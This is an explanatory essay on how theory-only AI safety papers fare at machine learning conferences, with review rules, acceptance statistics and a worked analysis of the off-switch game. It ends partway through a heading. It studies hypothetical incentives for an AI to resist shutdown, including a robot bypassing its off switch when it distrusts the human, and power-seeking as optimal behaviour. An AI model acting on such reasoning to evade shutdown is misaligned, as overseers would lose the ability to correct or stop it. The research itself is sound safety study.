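# Theory-only AI safety papers accepted at major machine learning conferences

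## What a theory-only AI safety paper is and how conferences choose papers

A theory-only AI safety paper is about how AI systems might cause harm or how to prevent it. Its main claims rest on definitions and proofs, and it includes no experiments on trained systems or people. Such papers are uncommon at the large machine learning conferences. Machine learning is mostly an experimental field, in which researchers train a system, measure it on standard tasks and compare it with earlier systems. Many reviewers expect every paper to include experiments of this kind, whether or not a written rule requires them. We call this expectation the experiments-required norm.

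Several safety papers were accepted without meeting it, including three well-known ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game between a human who can switch a robot off and a robot that can disable the switch. It appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gives tests for identifying an agent's incentives from a graph of its decision problem. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. It appeared at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

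A theory-only paper can include plots and worked examples. A plot that evaluates a formula at many points is not an experiment, because the proof already determines what it will look like. Worked examples, such as those Everitt and colleagues used to show how their tests apply to safety and fairness, are not experiments either. Toy simulations are harder to classify. A program that only computes the best behaviour in a small grid is a calculation. But if a paper trains a learning agent in that grid and reports what it learned, it contains an experiment, however small, because the result could have contradicted the paper's claims.

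In 2026 NeurIPS began asking authors to choose a contribution type. One type, "Theory", is for papers whose main contribution is analysis and proof, a looser standard than theory-only. NeurIPS (2026) lists the 2018 paper on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical account of how neural networks train, as an example. That paper would not be theory-only in the strict sense because it includes some illustrative experiments. Mathematical papers can also be classified elsewhere. The same list includes an impossibility proof about fairness under "Negative Results", and a largely theoretical paper that defined a new fairness measure under a separate track for evaluations and datasets.

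### States, rewards and policies

A lot of safety theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a battery that is charged, low or flat. Each minute the robot either cleans, for a reward of 1, or docks, for a reward of 0. Cleaning on a charged battery leaves it charged half the time and low the other half. Cleaning on a low battery runs it flat, and a flat robot earns nothing from then on. Docking always restores the charge. Each minute of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9.

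A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state. If V is a policy's expected total reward from a charged start, then "always clean" gives V = 1 + 0.9 × (½V + ½ × 1), because after the first minute the robot is either still charged or has one last minute of cleaning left. Solving this gives V ≈ 2.6. The policy "clean when charged, dock when low" gives V = 1 + 0.9 × (½V + ½ × 0.9V), so V ≈ 6.9. No other policy does better, so this is an optimal policy, meaning that it obtains the highest expected reward possible in the MDP.

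The reward does not depend directly on the battery. The robot that follows the optimal policy avoids going flat only because a flat robot cannot clean. If it avoided being switched off by its owner for the same reason, that would be a safety problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues motivated their game the same way, arguing that an agent needs no built-in survival instinct to resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

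Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse problem of inferring the reward from behaviour. An observer who sees the robot clean when charged and dock when its battery is low can't identify a unique reward. A reward of 2 for cleaning would lead to the same behaviour. A reward of 0 for everything is also consistent with it, since every policy is then optimal.

### From submission to decision

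Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references and appendices. Reviewers, who are other researchers, grade it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, give it an overall score from 1 to 6, and state how confident they are. Theorists usually put long proofs in an appendix, but reviewers are not required to read supplementary material. By the handbook's definition, even a "fairly confident" reviewer may not have checked the mathematics carefully. This matters for papers that consist of proofs, since their appendices can be long. The preprint of the power-seeking paper runs to 12 pages without its appendices and 44 with them.

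An area chair oversees the reviewers of each paper. The authors answer the reviews in a rebuttal, after which reviewers may change their scores. The NeurIPS (2026) timetable for its tracks gave authors five days for this, from July 22 to July 27. They could report new results but could not submit a revised paper. The reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper. The area chair writes a meta-review, a summary with a recommendation, and discusses the decision with a more senior chair. Scores inform the decision but don't determine it. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the organisers told area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". None of the three central papers received the preliminary meta-review introduced in the same post, which tells authors before the rebuttal which objections matter.

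NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, or 24.52%, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Accepted papers also receive a presentation grade. Most become posters, a smaller group become spotlights and a very few become talks, called orals. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a third-party count, lists 4,515 posters, 683 spotlights and 77 orals. The power-seeking paper was a spotlight in its year, so its reviewers or chairs thought it better than merely acceptable.

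The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) are similar to NeurIPS. AAAI and IJCAI are broader, covering logic, planning, game theory and the ethics of AI as well as machine learning, and IJCAI's 2026 call invites results on "any aspect of AI". Two of the three central papers appeared at these general conferences, which makes their acceptance less surprising. IJCAI filed the off-switch game under agent theories, cooperation and cooperative games, and its reviewers may well have been used to reading game theory. AAAI published *Agent Incentives* in a track on the philosophy and ethics of AI. Only the power-seeking paper was accepted at a machine learning conference, whose page for Turner and colleagues lists the keywords "Theory" and "Reinforcement Learning and Planning".

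The general conferences also reject many papers early. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI (2026) first assigns each paper three reviewers and rejects those with sufficiently negative reviews without a chance to reply. The remaining papers get more reviewers, for up to five reviews in total, and then a rebuttal. IJCAI's 2026 process is similar, with two reviews in the first phase. AAAI's rule for its 2023 meeting made it easier for unusual papers to advance, because they needed only one positive review out of two. The 2021 committee may have used a different threshold.

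Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, with their own organisers and lighter review. NeurIPS (2026) says in its reviewing guidelines that the ideas in workshop submissions may be only partly supported or still in progress. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning a paper presented there does not count as published and its authors may still submit it to a main conference. A workshop acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that a paper would satisfy main-conference reviewers.

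### Three explanations that could be wrong

Theory-only safety papers may be accepted because their models are simple enough (finite, fully observed, one decision) for a proof or short calculation to answer the paper's questions. The cleaning robot example is close to this, since it has three states and can be solved in two lines of algebra. A reviewer can see exactly what such a paper claims and check it in an afternoon. If this explains acceptance, theory-only safety papers with small models should be accepted more often than those with large or open-ended ones. Reviews that dismiss small models as toys, together with acceptances for very general theorems, would be strong evidence against this explanation.

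Another possible explanation is that the mathematical language mattered more than the size of the model. Reviewers already use MDPs, causal graphs and two-player games, so when a safety claim is written in these terms, they have to accept a new question but no new mathematics. If this is right, papers that introduce their own formalism should have more trouble getting accepted. The explanation would fail if those papers did just as well, or if a large share of rejected safety papers also used MDPs.

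The remaining candidate explanation is a decidable criterion, a condition that an algorithm can always check in finite time. Everitt and colleagues offer several for causal influence diagrams, which are directed graphs of what affects what and what the decision-maker observes. A program can check whether such a graph allows a given incentive. The tests are sound, so no incentive can exist where the test finds none, and complete, so wherever the test allows an incentive, some model with that graph has it. Reviewers might like this because it resembles a usable tool. But only one of the three central abstracts, theirs, mentions such a test, so it seems doubtful that every accepted paper must have one. A checkable test could still be an advantage, in which case papers with one should do better than similar papers without one.

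Tractability and familiarity tend to occur together. A finite MDP has both, so when a paper that uses one is accepted, the acceptance doesn't show which trait helped. Papers with only one of the traits are more informative, such as those that study a small model using unfamiliar mathematics or prove a very general theorem about MDPs.

Reviewers may also favor clear papers that contain a lot of work. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) compared reviewers' overall recommendations with their scores for particular qualities at ACL 2017, a conference on language processing. Recommendations correlated most strongly with "substance", meaning the amount of work (0.59), and with clarity (0.42). Their correlation with soundness was 0.01. The sample is small, from another field, and limited to papers whose authors and reviewers agreed to release them, but it suggests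 that a clearly written paper with extensive proofs might do well whatever its formalism.

Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, then called NIPS, had two separate committees review the same tenth of submissions, and the committees disagreed on more than a quarter of them, according to Kang and colleagues. A single acceptance is therefore poor evidence for any explanation of why papers are accepted.

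### Which reviews the public can read

NeurIPS has the longest public record of reviews among the venues of the three central papers. It began publishing anonymous reviews with accepted papers in 2013, and Kang and colleagues collected 9,152 reviews of 2,420 accepted papers from 2013 to 2017. Since 2021, the reviews have been on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use to manage peer review and, if they choose, publish the reviews.

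Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observers cannot recover a person's reward from behaviour without assumptions about how the person plans. NeurIPS (2018) published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer objected that its arguments about human behaviour were "not supported by any experimental clues", another praised it warmly, and the third raised the score after reading the authors' reply. The paper was accepted despite the objection, but the page has no scores or meta-review, so readers cannot tell how the reviews were weighed against each other. Reviews of accepted papers also cannot show how often the same objection leads to rejection.

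The difficulty is easy to put in figures. Let F be some trait, say the use of a familiar formalism. How much F helps is the ratio of the acceptance rate with F to the rate without it, and by Bayes' rule

P(accept | F) / P(accept | not F) = (P(F | accept) / P(not F | accept)) × (P(not F) / P(F)).

Reviews of accepted papers can help estimate only the first factor on the right. Suppose nine in ten accepted safety theory papers have the trait, which makes that factor 9. The same public record of accepted papers could then arise whether or not the trait affects acceptance. If half of all submitted safety theory papers have the trait, it multiplies the chance of acceptance by 9. If nine in ten have it, the second factor is 1/9 and the trait makes no difference.

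Rejected papers are therefore more useful than their number suggests, but few are public. NeurIPS now lets authors make their rejected papers public. Paper Copilot found 251 of the more than 16,000 papers rejected in 2025 on OpenReview, and authors who volunteer are unlikely to be typical. ICLR is far more open. Kang and colleagues were able to collect 172 accepted and 255 rejected papers from its 2017 meeting, with reviews of both.

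Nothing comparable exists for the two central papers at general conferences. IJCAI's *Reviewers' code of conduct* requires reviewers to keep reviews and discussion strictly confidential, and the proceedings page for the off-switch game has an abstract and keywords but no reviews. AAAI's page for *Agent Incentives* has no reviews either. Any explanation of why the two committees accepted these papers has to rely on the papers themselves, the tracks and keywords they appeared under, and how similar work was received elsewhere.

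## Whether conferences require experiments: the rules and the measurements

NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI all publish instructions for reviewers, and none of the recent versions requires experiments for acceptance. In 2026 NeurIPS also told reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking them. The expectation that papers include experiments remains in the score scales, which are worded as if a good paper has an "evaluation", and probably in what reviewers ask authors to add. The evidence on reviewers' habits is much weaker than the evidence on rules. It consists of a small count of papers by type, a survey from a neighbouring field and a few anecdotes.

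### The 2026 guidance for theory papers

NeurIPS has five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, and Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five, but NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) explain how to interpret the form's four criteria (quality, clarity, significance and originality) differently for each type.

For a Theory paper, quality depends first on whether the claims are correct. Reviewers don't have to verify every line of a proof, but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results. This partly conflicts with the rule that reviewers can skip the appendix, including any proofs in it. The guidance on clarity helps a little, because under it reviewers consider whether authors should outline the proof strategy, or the intuition behind a new definition, before the technical details.

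Reviewers should also judge a paper's quality by its assumptions, weighing them against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". A safety paper that assumes a finite MDP can cite a large body of reinforcement learning theory that does the same, but if a paper invents its own model of an agent, reviewers must decide for themselves whether the assumptions are reasonable. This gives familiar formalisms some advantage. The guidance on originality has the opposite effect, since reviewers can give credit for tools borrowed from other disciplines or for a completely new way to define a problem. Nothing in the guidance rewards a small model or a condition that a program can check.

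Under the rules, empirical evaluation "is not a necessary component" of a theory paper, and reviewers shouldn't penalise a paper for leaving it out. A new algorithm in such a paper need not outperform the best applied methods. Any experiments can simply explore what the theorems describe, without large datasets or competitive results.

A theory paper can be significant because it makes progress on a problem the field already studies or offers a new framework or definition. NeurIPS values good abstractions because they give researchers a vocabulary for emerging technologies and problems. This suits safety theory, since much of it concerns questions that machine learning researchers had not yet stated precisely. Everitt and colleagues, for example, contributed definitions of incentives and tests for them.

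Authors must request this treatment by choosing the paper's type when they submit, and neither they nor the reviewers can change the type later. Reviewers would judge a theory-only paper submitted as General by the ordinary criteria, which don't mention missing experiments. According to NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), each reviewer must select the paper's type on the form to confirm that they have read the guidance for it, and area chairs should consider whether reviewers are adapting to the type fairly.

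The remaining types suit theory-only safety papers less well. Concept & Feasibility is for ideas too large to validate in one paper. Authors can support such an idea with a combination of empirical, analytical and conceptual arguments, but the bar for significance and originality is high. Use-Inspired papers must serve an existing need among people outside the NeurIPS community. Reviewers are supposed to be wary of use cases constructed to present an interesting methodological problem, and a thought experiment about a robot with an off switch is close to being one.

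It is unclear whether NeurIPS wrote the new guidance because reviewers had been rejecting theory papers for lacking experiments. When it announced the types, NeurIPS said it aimed to cultivate a diversity of papers and did not mention past penalties. One can infer that the organisers expected some reviewers to penalise theory papers, since otherwise there would be little point in telling them not to. There is some support for this in the handbook, where NeurIPS tells area chairs to counter biases in the reviews, admits that unfashionable subjects often aren't treated fairly, and adds that not all papers require extensive computational experiments. But that passage is about new approaches in general, so it would help a paper on an unfashionable experimental topic as much as a theory paper.

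### Impossibility theorems as negative results

A paper proving that something cannot be done in AI safety can be submitted under the Negative Results type. NeurIPS asks for a negative result to rest on deeper analysis, which can be rigorous proof, careful experiments guided by conceptual conjectures, or a mixture, so a proof is enough here too. The paper doesn't have to offer a remedy, which is useful for safety work because a theorem may identify a danger that nobody yet knows how to remove.

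One of NeurIPS's two examples is *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which shows that a risk score can't, in general, satisfy several fairness criteria at once. The core of the argument takes only a few lines.

Suppose a lender's score estimates each applicant's probability of default, and that half of group A and a fifth of group B will default. One fairness condition is that the scores are accurate for each group, which implies a mean score of 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. A second condition is that people who will default have the same average score, x, in both groups. A third is that people who will repay have the same average score, y, in both groups. Averaging over each group gives

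Group A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

Group B: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

The first equation simplifies to x + y = 1 and the second to x + 4y = 1, so y = 0 and x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone who will default must have a score of exactly 1 and everyone else a score of exactly 0. No real lender can predict that well, so at least one of the conditions has to fail unless the two groups default at the same rate.

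An experiment would add nothing to this result, because any lender's data must satisfy the same two equations. NeurIPS notes that the paper's main contribution is a rigorous and surprising negative result that does not depend on empirical evaluations. The other example, a 2016 paper on why neural networks perform well on new data, combined experiments on specially prepared datasets with a theoretical analysis.

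The high bar for originality could be a problem for safety theorems, because a negative result must contradict something that many people believe. NeurIPS gives the example that a linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear boundary. This is provable, easy to state and important, but it surprises nobody. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring preferences would qualify as a negative result, but a reviewer who had always assumed something similar might not find it original.

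### Earlier rules and other conferences

All three central papers were published before this guidance existed. NeurIPS accepted the power-seeking paper in 2021. Under the following year's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022), reviewers had to ask whether a paper's claims were well supported, "e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results". The same question appears in the *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) and in the 2026 guidance for General papers. Under the written rules, then, proof has been acceptable support since at least 2022.

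A change in the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines between 2022 and 2025 probably helped theorists. In 2022 reviewers judged significance partly by whether the work advanced "the state of the art in a demonstrable way", a phrase that in machine learning usually refers to benchmark results. By 2025 reviewers were asked whether the work advanced understanding or knowledge of the topic. NeurIPS also told reviewers in 2025 that originality does not require an entirely new method. Neither version had guidance specific to theory.

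NeurIPS authors also complete a checklist that accommodates papers without experiments. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026) reprints it. Authors whose paper has no experiments answer "na" to the questions about reproducibility, training details and statistical significance. The checklist includes a warning that reviewers will dislike a "no" on reproducibility, but this applies only to papers with experiments. For theorems, the checklist calls for the full set of assumptions and a complete, correct proof, which can be in the supplement, preferably with a sketch in the main text.

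Under ICML's *2026 Reviewer Instructions*, reviewers check that the proofs are correct and the assumptions reasonable if a paper includes theoretical results, and that the experiments are well designed if it includes empirical results. The second check doesn't apply to a theory-only paper. ICML also counts removing restrictive assumptions from earlier theorems as a form of originality.

ICLR's *2026 Reviewer Guide* lists explaining a new theoretical finding as a possible goal of a paper, and tells reviewers to consider different things for different goals. It says a paper can be valuable without state-of-the-art results. Reviewers may ask for additional experiments, but these should be limited in scope and should test the paper's existing results more thoroughly. That rule would not allow reviewers to demand that a theory-only paper add a major experimental component.

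The two sample reviews in the same guide are less encouraging. Both papers reviewed combine an algorithm with some theory and some experiments. The favourable reviewer asks whether two theorems are new and can't follow one step of a proof, then raises four points about the experiments. The unfavourable reviewer's first objection is that the algorithm is "not well justified either by theory or practice", which suggests that theory might have been enough, but much of that review is about missing experimental details and unconvincing results. ICLR offers no sample review of a paper that consists only of proofs, so a new reviewer can learn more from these examples about criticising experiments than about judging a theorem presented without them.

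AAAI's reviewer instructions for 2026 accommodate theory the least. On evaluations, AAAI suggests that reviewers ask about baselines, metrics, benchmarks, error analysis, whether the empirical results support the claims, and whether others could replicate the evaluations. Its recommended summary of a paper includes how the idea "is realized as an implementation". It gives no advice for papers that have neither an implementation nor an evaluation. Some of the other questions suit proofs, such as whether there are errors or unstated assumptions, and reviewers don't have to follow the recommended structure. But AAAI warns that it may treat reviews without critical elements as non-substantive, which gives reviewers of theory-only papers a reason to find something to say about evaluation.

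Such a comment could hurt a paper more at AAAI, which rejects some submissions early. NeurIPS authors could cite the Theory guidance in their rebuttal, but AAAI authors whose first reviewers wanted benchmarks might never get to respond. The track may also matter, since reviewers in the philosophy and ethics track, which accepted *Agent Incentives*, were less likely to expect benchmarks. AAAI lists AI Alignment as one of three technical tracks for its 2027 meeting, so safety theorists will again have an alternative to the main track.

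### The word "evaluation" in the score scales

The clearest written evidence of a norm requiring experiments is the scale reviewers use for overall scores. To receive a 5 ("Accept") at NeurIPS in 2026, a paper should be technically solid and have, among other things, "good-to-excellent evaluation". Limited evaluation is the only example NeurIPS gives of a reason to reject a borderline paper, and weak evaluation is among the flaws that may justify a 2. The 2025 scale is almost identical, and the ten-point 2022 scale mentioned evaluation at every level except the lowest. ICML uses similar wording for its scores of 2, 4, 5 and 6.

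None of these scales defines "evaluation". A reviewer could take it to mean any suitable test of a paper's claims, in which case a complete proof is the best possible evaluation. But machine learning researchers usually use the word for tests on data. On that reading, a paper without experiments has no evaluation, and a reviewer who applied the scales literally could not give it more than a 4, however good its theorems were.

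The 2026 contribution types don't fully solve this problem because they change the meaning of the four criteria but not the overall scale. A reviewer might therefore give a Theory paper the highest grade for quality and still hesitate over the overall score. Most reviewers presumably use common sense, and the power-seeking paper was selected as a spotlight before the new guidance, so a theory-only safety paper could already do better than borderline.

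The organisers try to limit requests for more experiments. They ask reviewers who suggest a new experiment to explain what question it would answer, and to remember that authors may lack the computing power to run it quickly. They ask area chairs to separate core issues from distractions in the preliminary meta-review. NeurIPS lists an incorrect proof and a missing critical baseline as examples of core issues, and "unreasonable requests for additional experiments" as a distraction. The organisers would be unlikely to choose that example if such requests were rare.

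### How common theory papers and requests for experiments are

The share of accepted papers that contain only theory is one indirect measure of how reviewers behave, which conference rules can't show. For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wielinga tested how well a language model could classify NeurIPS 2024 papers and labelled 20 of them by hand as a benchmark. Two were theoretical, five were empirical, and 13 had both theoretical and experimental contributions.

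This is a tiny sample, and it's unclear how the 20 papers were chosen. Even if they were chosen at random, a 95% confidence interval for the share of purely theoretical papers would run from about 1% to 32%. Theory still seems common at NeurIPS, though usually combined with experiments, since 15 of the 20 papers had a theoretical contribution and 13 of those 15 also had experiments. Authors may have added experiments because they expected reviewers to want them, or because the experiments answered questions that the proofs left open.

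Readers can infer little about how reviewers treat theory from its share of accepted papers unless they also know how many theory papers were submitted. NeurIPS can now calculate the acceptance rate for theory directly, because every main-track submission has a declared type.

The hybrid form dates back to at least 2018, when *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* described the typical machine learning conference paper as one that takes up a problem, demonstrates an algorithm or an analysis, and reports experimental results. It argues that neither algorithms nor experiments are enough to examine whether the field's problems and methods are valid. Its description of the typical paper is an informed opinion rather than a count, and it acknowledges a conflict of interest in making the case for critical writing at conferences.

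There are better numbers on requests for experiments that authors cannot afford. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of natural language processing researchers, 30.1% of participants said that reviewers had asked them for additional experiments that were too expensive for them, including 77 who said this had happened more than once. Another 52.6% had never received such a request. 65.9% thought this kind of criticism was unjustified, and 83.7% wanted reviewers to have to justify their requests for more experiments.

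The survey is weak evidence at best on whether conferences require experiments. Its participants work in a heavily experimental field, and they were reporting their own experience as authors, which tends to make reviewers look unreasonable. It also leaves out requests that authors could afford to meet, so the share who have been asked for any additional experiments is presumably higher than 30.1%. The figures don't separate theory papers from the rest, and a reviewer who asks for a larger benchmark in an experimental paper may be content with a theorem in a theory paper.

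*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) includes a reviewer's account of one submission to a leading machine learning conference. Two other reviewers opposed acceptance. After the authors' response period ended, it emerged that both thought certain experiments were missing. One wanted a test that amounted to combining two existing methods, and the other wanted a closer study of the proposed method. The reviewer giving the account saw some merit in both suggestions but objected that they came too late for the authors to answer. The submission proposed a method, so this was not a dispute over a theory paper, but it does show that missing experiments can be the main obstacle to acceptance and that authors may not learn this in time.

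The similar complaint about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is more relevant, because theirs was a theory paper. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that many reviewers expect experiments and that some object when a theory paper has none, but it does not show how often that objection leads to rejection.

### What chance implies for a single acceptance

The disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 allows a rough estimate of how much luck is involved. Suppose each committee accepts a fraction a of the papers, and the committees disagree on a fraction d. Half of the disagreements must then be papers that the first committee accepts and the second rejects. The chance that the second committee would also accept a paper that the first has accepted is

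P(second accepts | first accepts) = (a − d/2) / a = 1 − d/(2a).

With a disagreement rate of 25% and the 2025 acceptance rate of 24.52%, a paper accepted by one committee would have a 49% chance of being accepted by another. For a paper that the first committee rejected, the chance is (d/2)/(1 − a), or about 17%. These numbers are only illustrative because the disagreement rate is from 2014, but modest changes to either input would not change the overall result.

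Reviewing is clearly better than random selection. Two committees that each accepted 24.52% of papers at random would disagree on 37% of them, and in the calculation above, acceptance by the first committee nearly triples a paper's chance of acceptance by the second. Still, any explanation of why a particular safety paper was accepted has to allow for the real possibility that another committee would have rejected the same paper, with the same formalism and theorems and no experiments.

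Resubmission adds to the difficulty because readers of a published paper usually see only the successful attempt. A rejected paper can go to another conference, and one with a 25% chance of acceptance each time has a 58% chance of being accepted within three attempts, if the decisions are independent.

Luck matters less when there are many papers to compare, but there are few theory-only safety papers. Even if a familiar formalism doubled a paper's chance of acceptance from 20% to 40%, which would be a very large effect, a small sample could easily miss it. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 80 submissions with a familiar formalism and 80 without, far more than the three central papers.

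Published reviews show what a paper's reviewers liked and disliked, which is worth knowing even if other reviewers would have decided differently. It is harder to tell from one set of reviews whether a reason is widely shared or particular to those reviewers, and a second experiment could help with that.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the year of the power-seeking paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the organisers kept the committees unaware of the experiment and the duplicates so that it would not influence them. Authors whose papers were duplicated learned of it just before the first reviews came out and had to answer each set of reviews independently. The analysis includes 118 duplicated papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the initial reviews. Authors are more likely to withdraw a paper when its reviews are bad,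 so excluding these papers would have biased the sample towards those with better reviews.

In two cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was "fatal". The organisers accepted both papers on conditions that the two committees set jointly, and both eventually appeared. A missing experiment could cause the same kind of disagreement if one committee considered it a minor gap and the other a reason to reject. Both sets of reviews are public on OpenReview for every duplicated paper that was accepted. To find out whether reviewers of theory papers share an expectation of experiments, one could count how often both committees independently complained that experiments were missing from the theoretical papers in this group.

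## The off-switch game at IJCAI 2017

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot built to serve a person would choose not to disable its own off switch. In their model, the robot leaves the switch working if it is unsure what the person wants and the person's decisions are a good enough guide to that. The central theorem has a proof of only a few lines. Later researchers have mostly accepted the proof and questioned its assumptions, especially about what the human knows and how accurate the robot's beliefs are.

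### The game and its theorem

The game has a human, a robot and one action the robot could take, such as sending an email for the human. The action is worth U to the human, and U can be negative. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value of U. Both players receive the same payoff. The set-up follows cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot maximises a reward that only the human knows.

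The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose its action to the human and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], where E is the expected value under the robot's belief. If the robot did not wait, it would take the better of its other two options, worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait is the difference:

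Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Compared with acting immediately, waiting for such a human avoids every loss, a gain of P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. Compared with switching off, waiting keeps every benefit, a gain of P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, and neither can be negative, so Δ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks both positive and negative values of U are possible. If the robot is sure that the action is good, waiting and acting are equally valuable.

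The same reasoning underlies a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Here the information is the sign of U, which the human's choice reveals. This is also why uncertainty matters in this game when it often doesn't in reinforcement learning. If an agent in an MDP can never learn more about its reward, replacing its uncertainty with the average reward doesn't change its behavior. An agent with an off switch can learn more, because someone pressing the switch is evidence that the action was bad.

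The theorem would fail if the human pressed the switch at random. Waiting would then be worth a fixed fraction of E[U], so it could never be better than both acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an earlier model of shutdown by Soares and colleagues (2015) is essentially this case, which explains why that model could at best make a robot indifferent to its switch.

### An example with a fallible human

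Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.6, since the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The incentive to wait is the difference, 0.4.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

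and the robot defers only while this is more than 0.2, so e must be below 0.4. If the human chooses by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 0.1 and the robot bypasses the switch.

More generally, if the action is good with probability q, and q is at least one half, acting is worth 2q − 1 and waiting is worth q − e. The robot defers only while e is less than 1 − q, meaning that the human errs less often than the robot would by acting alone. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good would bypass the off switch if the human had a 2% error rate.

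Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of this for a robot that is certain of U. For such a robot, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. They think this is sometimes the right behaviour, as when an autonomous car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It's clear what the car should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper on human override, cites a related result by Milli and colleagues that a robot acting on the preferences it has inferred can serve an imperfectly rational human better than one that follows every instruction. However, the same rule would also excuse an overconfident robot from obeying a competent adult.

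### Irrational humans and normal beliefs

People rarely make mistakes at a constant rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also considered a "noisily rational" human, who errs more often when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β makes the human's choices more random. In the example above, where the stakes are always 1, the error rate stays below 0.4 as long as β is less than about 2.5.

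They combined this with a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ². For a normal distribution, E[π(U)U] equals μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises. Subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

where C is the event that the human overrules the choice the robot would have made alone. The first term is the benefit of having a human whose choices depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the cost of the human overruling a choice that the robot expects to be right. If μ is 0, there is no such cost, and the robot defers to anyone who is on average more likely to allow better actions. If μ is far from 0, the human has to be much more reliable.

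When the human is rational, the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty about whether the action is good. If μ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the incentive is about 0.31. Halving σ reduces it to about 0.12. Keeping σ at 1 but raising μ to 1 reduces it to about 0.08, because the robot is then fairly sure that the action is good.

Most of the paper's graphs show this kind of calculation, using formulas rather than experiments to plot Δ against the mean and spread of the robot's belief or the human's irrationality. Another set comes from a modified game in which a designer builds a robot for a customer. The customer's preferences vary, and the customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of U. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence justifies. Making it more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value, and the loss is steeper when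 the robot has four or eight possible actions than when it has one. These graphs are closer to a simulation, but they involve no trained system or human participants, so the paper is still theory-only.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected to how the game models the human. They argued that an analysis with an irrational human is not fully game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players. They also argued that neither normally distributed beliefs nor noisily rational choices are realistic in most cases. They replaced the human with a rational player whose utility function is random, sometimes the true one and sometimes its exact opposite. For example, a human who errs 10% of the time is modelled as a rational player whose utility function is reversed 10% of the time.

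In their version, the robot's decision depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. Separating the two kinds of error is useful because a human may make only one of them. In the example, a human who approves everything makes no mistakes about good actions but is always wrong about bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by bypassing the off switch.

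Wängberg and colleagues overstate their result when they claim a complete account for any belief and any kind of irrationality. Their formula multiplies the human's average success rate by the average stakes, which is correct only if mistakes are unrelated to the size of the stakes. Suppose good actions are worth 0.1 half the time and 1.9 the other half, and the human is always right about the large ones but only half the time about the small ones. The success rate is 75% and the average value is 1, so the formula gives waiting a value of 0.75 when the action is good. The correct figure is (0.05 + 1.9)/2 = 0.975. Noisily rational humans make this pattern of mistakes. The original definition of Δ handles it correctly because it allows any belief and any π. The objection to the special assumptions is reasonable, but the main theorem doesn't use them.

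### Robots with the wrong model

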